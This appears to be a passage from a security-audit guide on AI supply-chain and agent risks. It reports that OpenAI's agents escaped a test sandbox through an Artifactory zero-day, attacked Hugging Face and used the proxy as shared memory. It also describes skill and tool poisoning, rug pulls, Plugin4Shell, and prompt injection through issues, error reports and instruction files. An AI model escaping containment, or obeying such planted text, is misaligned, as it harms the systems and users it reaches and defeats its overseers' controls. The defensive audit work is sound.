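OpenAI's technical report in August added details about the company's internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. "At least one" is compatible with Hatagale's eleven nodes, but the two sources give quite different impressions of how much the intruder controlled.

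Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says it checked its published packages and container images and found them clean. It closed both entry paths, rebuilt the compromised nodes, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

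An auditor at a company that uses the hub can't inspect these repairs. The company can replace its own tokens and check the models it uses against hashes it saved before 11 July. If it saved none, it has to rely on Hugging Face's assurance.

### Barriers, questions and evidence

The table lists a barrier for each stage. An auditor can use it for any service that processes uploads, and should run the tests with harmless files on a separate copy of the service.

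| Stage | Barrier | Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loader reads the upload | No uploaded code, and no references to files outside the upload | Can an upload make the worker run a script or open another file? | Loader settings, and a test dataset that tries to read a harmless marker file on the worker |
| The service processes the configuration | Templates that cannot evaluate expressions | Which fields pass through a template engine? | A list of those fields, and a test in which a sum written as a template comes back as text instead of its answer |
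| Code runs on the worker | One sandbox per job | What could hostile code find there? | A list of every file, variable and credential visible inside a test job |
| The worker obtains the node's identity | No route to cloud metadata | Can a job contact the metadata service? | A failed connection from a test job in each cluster |
| The intruder creates a powerful pod | Strict admission rules, which decide what pods a cluster accepts | Who can create pods, and which ones does the cluster refuse? | The permissions of every service account, and a log entry showing that the cluster rejected a privileged test pod |
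| Stolen credentials open other clusters | Short-lived, narrow credentials | What does each credential open, and when does it expire? | An inventory with scopes and expiry times, and a failed attempt to use one cluster's credential on another |
| Data leaves | Blocked outbound traffic | Where can a job send data, including through the service itself? | Firewall rules, failed test connections, and a list of places the job can write to |

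Written policies are weak evidence for any of these rows. A policy may forbid privileged pods while a setting exempts the part of the cluster where uploads run. The auditor therefore needs to run each test from where hostile code would run, under the same account.

Processing each upload in a new sandbox, and deleting the sandbox afterwards, keeps uploaded code away from other users' data. An ordinary container may not be strong enough, because all containers on a node share its operating system kernel, and a kernel flaw can let code escape. A small virtual machine for each job gives better separation but costs more to run. The sandbox should hold only the upload and the software needed to process it. Hugging Face's worker had secrets in its environment variables, so the intruder could steal them before running any code.

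**Outbound traffic.** A firewall would not have blocked all the data leaving Hugging Face, because some of it went through the hub itself. Results from the worker went into datasets that the intruder controlled, and Hugging Face's public interface served them like any other dataset. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* lists 544 files that the intruder left in two public repositories in less than nine hours. Limiting each job to writing results for its own upload would block some of this traffic, but a preview could still show the uploader a stolen file, because previews return what the loader read. It is therefore safest to give the worker no access to secrets.

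**Credentials.** Rapid7, a security company, recommends that processing workers run on a separate part of the network and have no broad access to cloud credentials, but some parts of a service do need powerful credentials. Tailscale, which makes the private-network software that Hugging Face used, describes two ways to avoid storing long-lived credentials where an intruder could read them. A vault can issue temporary credentials and never release the permanent ones behind them. A proxy can add the credential to a program's request and forward it, so the program never holds the credential. Tailscale sells such a proxy, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but either method would have made the store of 136 keys less useful to steal.

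Neither method removes the need for narrow permissions, because an intruder who controls a program can still send requests through it. Signing keys need particular care, since someone who copies one can keep making new tokens after the old ones expire. Hatagale recommends keeping signing keys in a system that signs on request without releasing them.

**Admission rules.** A rule rejecting privileged pods would have blocked the step the intruder used to take over a node. An unprivileged pod can still be dangerous if its account can read the cluster's secrets or run commands in other pods. The auditor should also look for those permissions, particularly in storage drivers and other supporting software that teams install once and seldom review.

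### Rating ordinary weaknesses

Known kinds of attack were enough for every stage. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* compares the chain to findings that would have seemed routine in a penetration test in 2015. Audit reports often rate such findings as low risk because an attacker would have to find several and combine them in the right order.

That reasoning is weaker when an attacker can try thousands of combinations with little effort. Most of the intruder's 17,613 actions achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56, about 0.3%, that copied data out. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

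An auditor can rate each weakness by what it would allow an attacker to do if the previous barrier had failed. Access to the metadata service, for example, gives untrusted code on the worker a direct route to the node's credentials, though it looks minor when only trusted code runs there. The auditor should therefore test each row of the table even if every earlier row passed.

Larkfield's training server has several of the same weaknesses, because it holds customers' conversations and has open internet access when it loads the public dataset. Larkfield could instead load the dataset in a temporary sandbox without credentials or a network connection, save the records as plain text and copy only that text to the training server. The records might still be poisoned, but the dataset's settings would never run on the server that holds customer data.

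### A package proxy also needs an audit

The agents first had to escape from OpenAI's test environment, which had no direct internet access but could install packages through JFrog's Artifactory. Artifactory is a package proxy, which downloads packages from public registries, keeps copies and gives them to machines that aren't allowed online. A company might well install one to enforce pinned versions and delayed updates.

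The proxy must communicate with both the restricted machines and the internet, so a flaw in it can connect the two. OpenAI confirmed, in a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, that its models gained internet access through a zero-day (a flaw with no fix yet) in Artifactory. Fortune (2026) reports that JFrog has since fixed the flaw.

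Once online, the agents found a public service, set up by a customer of the cloud company Modal, that compiled and ran submitted programs without requiring a login. According to Hatagale, the agents gained full control of its sandbox in two ways, one of which was putting a command in the field for the submitted file's location. As at Hugging Face, the service passed the contents of a field meant for plain data to software that could execute them. The agents then attacked Hugging Face from that sandbox.

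JFrog's July release, 7.161.15, fixed eight listed vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI's findings. One of them, a server-side request forgery flaw described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), let someone with permission to read a certain type of repository make Artifactory request unintended web addresses and return the responses. Such a flaw lets a machine that can contact only a proxy like Artifactory use the proxy's network access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65618* (2026) describes a similar flaw that could expose internal services.

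Both entries have a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. However, ToolsLib (2026) reports that JFrog warns in its release notes of a critical attack if someone combines several of the flaws on an installation that allows anonymous access, which is off by default. It isn't certain that the agents used any of these flaws, because neither company had confirmed it when it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* appeared.

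According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had already used the proxy, Artifactory, to communicate with one another in May and had compromised it in early July, causing an outage. JFrog adds that the agents could use the proxy as shared memory because an upload credential had been left behind. Machines that only install packages don't need such a credential.

For a package proxy, an auditor should check:

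- whether anonymous access is off, and whether accounts for installing packages can only read
- whether a firewall outside the proxy limits its connections to the registries it needs, and blocks internal services and cloud metadata
- which version is running, and how quickly the team installed the last few security updates
- whether anyone investigated past outages as possible attacks

The firewall matters most because it can still limit an attacker who has found an unknown flaw in the proxy. Regular updates are also necessary. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) covers another Artifactory flaw, which attackers were reportedly exploiting by September. The flaw affects versions before 7.161.20, so a company that installed July's fix and then stopped updating would have been exposed again.

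### Pickle over a network in LeRobot

A service can receive a dangerous object in a network message as well as in an uploaded file. LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics platform, can run a robot's heavier calculations on a server with powerful GPUs. The robot and the server exchange messages over a network, and the receiving program passes each message's contents to Python's pickle loader.

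VPNCentral's *Hugging Face LeRobot flaw enables unauthenticated remote code execution* explains that the connection had no login and no encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could send it a malicious pickle and run code there. The program on the robot's side had the same flaw. The vulnerability became public in April 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), its entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities.

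OSV lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected. PT Security's *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists all versions before 0.6.0. This suggests that 0.6.0 contains a fix, but an auditor should confirm it in the code.

A scanner of stored model files would miss this problem because the pickle exists only as a message in transit. The auditor has to search the source code for calls that deserialize data and trace where the data comes from. Comments that silence security warnings are a good place to start. The infosecge blog post *CVE-2026-25874* reports that LeRobot's code had such comments beside the dangerous calls. If so, an automated check would have flagged the problem had its warnings stayed on.

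The auditor should then try to connect to the service from another machine without credentials. Restricting the service to a private network and requiring a login would reduce the risk, but an attacker who took over a permitted robot could still send a malicious pickle. A message format that can hold only data would prevent messages from running code. Larkfield has no robots, but its support assistant also runs on a server that receives messages from other programs, so the auditor should find out how that server decodes them.

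## Vetting agent skills, plugins and tool servers

Larkfield's coding agent depends on a plugin and an MCP server that outsiders wrote. Each can supply both text that the agent's model reads and code that runs, so an auditor has to examine the text and the code together.

### What an agent loads, and when

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description. The agent uses these to decide whether the skill is relevant to a request. If it is, the agent adds the rest of the file, which contains instructions in ordinary prose, to the model's context. The folder can also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

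A plugin can bundle several skills with other parts, such as hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and settings for MCP servers. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, published a shared plugin format, Agent Plugins 1.0, in August 2026.

An MCP server sends the agent each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The server can run on the user's machine or its publisher's.

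| Component | What the model reads | What can run | Access it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | The description from the start, and the instructions once a request matches | The skill's scripts | Everything the agent's account can use |
| Plugin | The text of its skills and the descriptions of its tools | Scripts, hooks and local servers, some without any decision by the model | Everything the agent's account can use |
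| Local MCP server | Tool descriptions from the start, and results after each call | The server program | The account that started it, and any credentials in its settings |
| Remote MCP server | The same as for a local server | The publisher's code, on the publisher's machines | Whatever the customer's credential allows |

Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin runs outside a sandbox, with all the permissions of the user who installed it. The user consents once, at installation. After that, a skill can invoke a command that runs a script that contacts an MCP server, without separate consent for any of those steps.

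### Why prose needs the same review as code

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing PowerPoint presentations. Near the end, the skill's editing instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script that uploads the finished file to an outside server.

A reviewer has to read the instructions and the script together to see that every presentation the user edits will leave the computer. The instructions describe what looks like a routine backup, and the script performs an upload, as many legitimate skills do.

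The upload address contains the word "skillject", the name of a research system for poisoning skills, so this copy may have come from an experiment. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillJect hides harmful code in a helper script and has a language model rewrite SKILL.md until running the script looks like a normal part of the task. In a test on 100 skills from ClawHub, the skill marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, SkillJect succeeded in 34% to 57% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

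Models vary a lot in how well they resist planted instructions. Mecca and colleagues also describe Skill-Inject, a test with 202 combinations of a planted instruction and an ordinary task. The attacks succeeded 7% to 17% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% on Google's Gemini models. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer can't know in advance which instructions a model will refuse. The safe approach is to read each instruction like code, assuming the agent will carry it out.

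### Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs drew attention to an attack called tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions unrelated to describing the tool. For example, the description of a date-formatting tool might end with a request to first open a private file and copy its contents into an extra input field. An employee who sees only "format date" in an approval window would have no reason to refuse.

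Because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools, text from one server can influence how it uses a tool from another.

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, measured how often such instructions work. After a text-cleaning tool was approved, they changed its description to include a request for one extra tool call. Across seven agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent around a model), the attack achieved its exact goal in 20.2% of tasks.

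Results varied widely around that average. With the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code made additional calls in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none of 300. The researchers suggest that each framework's own prompts affect whether the model treats the added text as part of the normal procedure. A model's test result in one framework is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

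The 20.2% figure also understates the damage. One attack was meant to make the agents overwrite a research note with particular text. The agents wrote that text in only 14.4% of tasks but altered the note in 42.4%, often by overwriting it with the wrong text.

### Changes after approval

In a rug pull, a publisher gets a harmless tool approved and then makes it malicious in a later update. If the update changes the code but not the description, the model reads nothing suspicious. Kan and colleagues call the underlying weakness the tool update gap, because the agent still trusts a tool after the code that someone checked has been replaced.

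Their updated text cleaner still cleaned text, but it also sent fake credentials to a test server, placed an order through a test service, or overwrote a file. The researchers ran 100 tasks for each of these three goals on each of the seven frameworks. The attack succeeded in every task, and the user still received the correct text in 99.6% of them. Across a wider set of models and tools, the success rate was 97.6%.

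We can learn little about the models from such a high rate, since the harmful code runs whenever the model calls the tool. More importantly, none of the frameworks examined the changed code before running it. When the researchers instead submitted the malicious version for initial approval, the language model they had added as a code reviewer stopped it in all 105 rounds. The researchers wrote the tools and switched the versions themselves, so the study doesn't show how often a bad update would reach real users.

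They also tested ways to check an update:

- **Exact hashes** stop every malicious change, along with every bug fix, until somebody approves the new version.
- **Similarity limits** accept an update if the file has changed only a little. No limit worked, because two of the three malicious updates changed the file less than any of 20 legitimate new features did.
- **Code review by a language model** rejected 98.3% of malicious updates written in readable code. After the researchers obscured the code with PyArmor, a commercial tool for protecting Python programs, the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks.
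- **Trial runs in a sandbox** raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious versions and none of 30 tests of harmless ones, even with obscured code. However, a version that checked whether it was in the sandbox behaved well there and attacked outside it.

The package scanner SkillFortify accepted all three malicious packages with obscured code. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, rejected all three, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates whose code was obscured in the same way. A firm with one or two plugins can be as strict as SkillSpector, because it can choose plugins whose code it can read.

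Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code someone examined rather than to the tool's name. They add that even approved code needs enforced limits on what it can do.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces already had a way to tie approval to exact code, which was to pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. In September 2026 the company Air Security, or AIR, disclosed that four major coding agents didn't check whether they had received that commit. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how it worked in Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot:

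1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records the hash of the reviewed commit, a string of 40 characters.
2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch (a named line of development) with that same string as its name, puts different code in it and makes it the default branch.
3. The agent asks git, the version-control software, for the string. Git finds a branch and a commit that both match, and chooses the branch.
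4. The agent installs the branch's code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Google's Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit but then referred to it by a temporary label, FETCH_HEAD. If the repository's default branch was also named FETCH_HEAD, git used that branch instead of the fetched commit.

The missing check takes one line of code. After git writes the files to disk, the agent has to look up which commit they came from and stop if it isn't the pinned commit.

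AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer reviewed commit, the agent repeats the faulty step, and the attacker's code can replace a plugin that was safe when the user installed it.

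AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. The table gives their responses as of 21 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What an auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Confirm the version on every machine |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Confirm the version on every machine |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix | Look for a later fix, and until there is one, check the installed commit by hand |
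| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and won't fix it | Replace it |

Google recommends moving to its newer agent, Antigravity, which doesn't use the same pinning system. Switching avoids this flaw, but an auditor would then need other evidence of which plugin version is running.

Exposure also depends on where the plugin's code is stored. According to AIR, GitHub rejects any branch name of 40 hexadecimal characters, the format of a commit hash. This blocks the attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot for plugins hosted on GitHub. Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow such names. A rule against hash-like names wouldn't by itself stop the Gemini CLI variant, which uses an ordinary word.

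AIR has a commercial interest in the story because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers. However, the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account. Those fixes don't close the tool update gap. Kan and colleagues' attack worked on Claude Code 2.1.284 and Codex 0.159.3, which are both later than the repaired versions.

### Takeovers of trusted skills

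To use Plugin4Shell, an attacker has to control the repository of a plugin that people already use. One way is to publish a useful plugin and wait for people to install it. In an earlier test, AIR built a plugin that spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed.

An attacker can also take over somebody else's repository, which AIR calls SkillJacking. AIR reports that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked from their original maintainers and that they reached 134,000 agents. Those agents were exposed, but not necessarily harmed. As with abandoned model names on Hugging Face, a skill keeps its address and reputation when a stranger takes control, so an auditor should check who owns the repository now and whether the owner has changed since the skill was approved.

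### The Claude Code extension of 29 October 2026

Developers often use a coding agent through a code editor extension, which makes the editor's marketplace another supplier. On 29 October 2026, a maliciously modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* says the copy was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users.

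Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the macOS security company Phorion found code added to the extension's main file, which ran as soon as the editor loaded that file. The rest of the file looked like the normal extension. The added code put the attacker's key on the list of keys that SSH, a remote login system, accepts on that computer. It then tried to switch SSH on and open a connection through which the attacker could log in. It also sent out details of the computer, including the names of settings that appeared to hold passwords or keys, but not their values.

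Switching on SSH requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines. Cursor says the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. Phorion points out that this did not protect Macs that already had remote login on. In either case, the code added the key, sent out the details and installed scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

Cursor's English notice lists only version 2.1.313 as malicious, but the Japanese edition, *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists 2.1.312, so an auditor should search for both. Phorion reported finding the extension on Open VSX, a separate marketplace, but Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputes that Open VSX was affected.

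Microsoft says Anthropic confirmed that its own systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH* notes that Cursor hasn't explained how the intruder got in. Sharma observes that checking the publisher's name didn't help because the listing was genuine. Delaying updates by three days would have kept both versions out.

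### How common malicious skills are

Counts of malicious skills vary by a factor of more than 70, mainly because researchers sampled different marketplaces at different times and used different standards of proof. Zhao and colleagues report results from two security companies that examined ClawHub in early 2026. Koi Security found that 341 of 2,857 entries were malicious. Snyk collected 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another catalogue, skills.sh, and confirmed that 76 contained malicious material.

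The largest of these studies, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (USENIX Security 2026), collected 98,380 skills from public registries and searched them with fixed patterns and GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran suspicious skills in a sandbox to observe their behavior. The searches flagged 4,287 skills, of which the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
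|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.2% |

Koi's high share probably reflects a burst of uploads by one group of attackers. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that the ClawHavoc campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar count, 824, from when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills, or about 8%. The percentage fell because the marketplace grew, so it is a poor guide to the risk of any particular skill.

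The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, since a skill that stayed inactive in the sandbox would not have been confirmed. Snyk used a broader measure and found at least one security issue in 1,467 of the skills it examined, or 37%. Most of those skills have weaknesses, such as careless handling of passwords, but show no sign that the author meant harm. An auditor should still report these weaknesses, but under a separate heading from malware.

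### What skill scanners catch

Recall and precision are useful for comparing scanners. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, and precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious.

**Rule-based scanners** look for known signs of an attack, such as suspicious commands or phrases. They are fast and give the same answer every time, but their rules can't cover every way an attacker might word an instruction. Mecca and colleagues report that these scanners caught only 21% to 35% of the attacks that used prompt injection or tried to control the agent in MalSkillBench, a test set of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills.

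**Language-model reviewers** read the whole package and judge whether its behaviour fits its purpose. The best caught up to 98% of malicious skills on MalSkillBench. SkillSecurer, by Mecca and colleagues, found all 345 instructions planted in its tests. Those attacks were prepared in advance, so the result doesn't show how well SkillSecurer would do against someone who kept rewriting an attack until it passed. Because a language-model reviewer reads untrusted text, an injected instruction could manipulate it too, so it should have no access to tools.

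SkillLite, from Ou and colleagues, is designed for small models that a firm can run on its own machines. Ordinary code first collects evidence of suspicious behaviour from every file. The model then infers from SKILL.md which abilities the skill should need and compares the evidence with them. Network access would be normal for a skill that deploys software but odd for one that edits documents. SkillLite's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.905 and 0.966 on two benchmarks. It fell to 0.807 on a set built from malicious skills that researchers had found in public registries, so the benchmark scores are probably optimistic.

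**Program analysis across text and code** is meant for cases like the PowerPoint skill. The scanner by Zhao and colleagues uses a language model to translate each instruction into a simple operation, such as "read this file" or "send this data". It also analyses the scripts and combines the results in one graph of how data moves. It then applies fixed rules to find dangerous paths in the graph, such as a private file that ends up on an outside server. On 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, the method had a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 95.2%, averaged over five models. It depends on a correct translation. It also ignores sentences that describe no operation, so it would probably miss text that only biases the agent's advice.

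The precision figure comes from a test in which half the skills were malicious. As with model files, precision would be far lower on a real marketplace. The test results imply that the scanner wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless skills. At the same rates, only about 4% of its alerts across all of ClawHub would be genuine, close to the 3.7% of flagged skills that *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed. Both teams followed their scans with further checks.

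### A vetting procedure

Since each method misses something different, an auditor should combine them:

1. **List the contents.** Work from the installed copy, because the public repository may differ. Include hidden files, hooks, server settings and every web address in the text.
2. **Write down what the component needs.** One sentence about its purpose should be enough to decide which files, commands and websites it has to use.
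3. **Read the prose and the code together.** For each instruction, find what would happen if the agent obeyed it, and follow it into any script it mentions. Question every action that isn't on the list of needs.
4. **Scan it.** Use a rule-based scanner and a language-model reviewer. Reject code that is too obscured for a person to read.
5. **Run it in a sandbox with fake credentials.** Record the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. Since code can behave differently in a sandbox, a clean run supports the earlier steps but can't replace them.
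6. **Approve the exact files.** Save their hashes, turn off automatic updates, and compare the hashes again after every installation.
7. **Repeat the review when anything changes.** That includes the owner of the repository, a tool's description and the content behind a link.

The procedure works well for Larkfield's plugin because the whole plugin is on the build server. Suppose the auditor finds a hook that downloads the latest version whenever the agent starts, and an instruction to send the logs of failed tests to the developer's website. The developer may have added both for good reasons, but the hook would replace the approved version with any later release, and the logs could contain private code. Larkfield makes its own copy of the plugin, deletes the hook and the instruction, and approves the hashes of the remaining files.

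The MCP server is harder to vet because Larkfield can't see its code. The auditor can review the saved tool descriptions as instructions to the agent, and configure the agent not to start a session if the descriptions have changed. These checks would catch a poisoned description, but not a malicious change to the code behind a tool.

Larkfield therefore has to limit what the server could do if it were hostile. The current credential gives it access to every repository, but the server only needs to read public issues and open pull requests. Larkfield can replace the credential with one that allows only those actions, and only on the public repository.

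| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin that runs is the one Larkfield reviewed | The hashes match after installation and after a restart | Supported |
| The plugin's script contacts no outside address | A reading of the code, and a sandbox run with no connections | Supported |
| The MCP server does only what its descriptions state | Unchanged descriptions, but no access to the code | Not established |
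| The MCP server can't read private repositories | A failed attempt to open one with the new credential, and proof that the old credential no longer works | Supported |

If Larkfield needs a better answer on the third claim, it can run its own small MCP server with readable code and pinned packages. Larkfield would have to maintain the server, but an auditor could check it with the same seven steps used for the plugin.

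## Auditing coding agents and build systems that read outside text

Public issues are at the top of Larkfield's ranking, and vetting the plugin and the MCP server doesn't change that. An auditor finds out what a stranger's text could do by tracing it from the stranger to the most valuable thing the agent's tools can reach.

Many projects have a similar setup. The agent often runs in a build workflow, a file of steps that a service such as GitHub Actions carries out after an event in a repository, such as a new issue. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub in September 2026 that referred to Anthropic's ready-made action for running Claude Code.

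### Tracing one path

The auditor follows one piece of outside text at a time and looks for proof of each step in a file or a log:

1. Find where the text enters the model's context. A workflow may paste an issue's title into the prompt, or the agent may fetch the text later.
2. List the tools the agent can call without a person's approval. A shell counts as every program on the machine.
3. List what those tools can reach, including saved tokens, environment variables and files that another workflow will use.
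4. Continue until the path reaches a secret, a release or a barrier that the auditor has tested.

| Outside text | How it usually reaches the model |
|---|---|
| Issue title or description | The workflow pastes it into the prompt |
| Pull request | The workflow pastes in the description and copies the changed files into the agent's working folder |
| README or code comment | The agent opens the file during its task |
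| Error report | A monitoring tool returns it through an MCP server |

An auditor who reads only the workflow file will probably miss the last two. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running applications. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key for sending these reports, so anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. The security company Tenet wrote false reports that looked like Sentry's repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix open errors, the agent fetched the false report and ran the command in it. Tenet claims an 85% success rate across popular agents, but it sells agent security and ran the tests itself.

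A path can also go through the model's answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the repository of OpenAI's Codex. An agent read each new issue and suggested labels, and a script in a separate job applied them. A stranger could therefore influence the script by opening an issue, even if the agent had no access to the script. Wrong labels do little harm, but the same design is dangerous if the script can publish something. The script should accept only answers from a fixed list.

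### Instruction files in a pull request

An agent that reviews a pull request can load a stranger's version of the project's instruction file (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md), because the workflow usually copies the proposed version of the repository into the agent's working folder before the review starts.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this by running real workflows in temporary repositories. In one test, a pull request added a security module with a flaw in how it compared secret tokens. It also added an instruction file stating that a different team reviewed such comparisons. Claude left the flaw out of its review, but reported it when the researchers removed the instruction file.

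Seven of the nine models they tested followed the planted file in both instruction-file attacks. Only three of the nine were vulnerable to any of the comparable attacks through the text of a pull request or issue. Training a model to distrust such text therefore helps little if the software around it presents a stranger's file as the owner's. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, but the researchers ran each attack only five times, and an attack that fails five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%.

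Other attacks targeted credentials. GitHub's standard step for copying a repository saves an access token on the machine for later steps to use, and an agent with a shell can read it. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this. The researchers compared this setting with other defences on nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
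|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the token | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove all .md files from the copy | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The three defences above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence for that defence, because all nine attacks came from authors outside the trusted list. The two attacks that survived the combined defences were a description that misled the reviewer and an attempt to increase the cost of running the model. Limiting the agent to comments prevented automatic merging but stopped none of the nine attacks, and a person who relies on the agent's review could still approve the flawed code.

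An auditor should test a copy of the real workflow, because a simulated one may lack the real workflow's saved token or network rules. AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated tools, missed 10 of 14 attacks that had worked in live runs.

### What static analysis finds and misses

Static analysis examines files without running them. One form, taint analysis, marks as tainted every value that a stranger can write and follows it wherever the workflow copies it. The tool raises an alert if a tainted value reaches a dangerous place, called a sink, without passing an effective guard, such as a rule that only maintainers can start the agent.

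Ordinary taint analysis can't track tainted data through a language model, because the model generates new text instead of copying its input. Wang and colleagues' tool, TaintAWI, treats a model's answer as tainted if its prompt is tainted. It doesn't count an instruction to ignore injections as a guard, because the model reads that instruction alongside the attack.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows that used AI. It flagged 519, which they reviewed by hand, judging 496 exploitable. At the time of writing, 26 maintainers had responded to their reports and accepted or fixed 24 cases. The researchers then checked how many of the 496 exploitable workflows other tools had found.

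| Tool | Alerts | Cases found, out of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| CodeQL, with added rules | 1,486 | 76 |
| Opengrep, with rules from the company Aikido | 1,658 | 73 |
| Argus, with added rules | 831 | 66 |

TaintAWI's score is perfect because the 496 cases are its own findings. The other tools did badly mainly because in most of the cases the tainted text passes through a model's answer into a later script, and none of them follow that path. They found between 64% and 76% of the 103 cases in which the tainted text reached an agent directly. The researchers also reviewed 400 alerts that only the other tools had raised, and found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed. It probably missed many more, since the other tools raised thousands of alerts that nobody reviewed.

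TaintAWI traces paths from event details such as titles, descriptions, comments and branch names, so it would probably miss a path that starts in a README, an error report or a pull request's instruction file. It can also miss a path after a repair that Wang and colleagues recommend to workflow authors, which is to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text through a restricted command. This keeps the stranger's words out of the operator's prompt, but the model still reads them. An auditor should keep the row in the table and check the agent's tools as before.

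### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, which pasted the issue's title into Claude's prompt and let Claude run shell commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness later that month. His *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains how a title could lead Claude to install a package whose installation script ran an attacker's code. The workflow's token could only read the code and write to issues, so an attacker at first seemed to have little to gain beyond the key for the model.

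An attacker could reach Cline's releases through GitHub's cache, which stores files that workflows reuse to save time. Cline published a test version every night, and the nightly workflow took its installed packages from the cache. Willison (2026) points out that the issue workflow stored its packages under the same cache key. A workflow can't overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker with code running in the issue workflow could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine packages, then store altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would run the altered packages, giving them access to its publishing tokens, which could also publish ordinary releases.

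Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to get a response. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, according to the maintainers' *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

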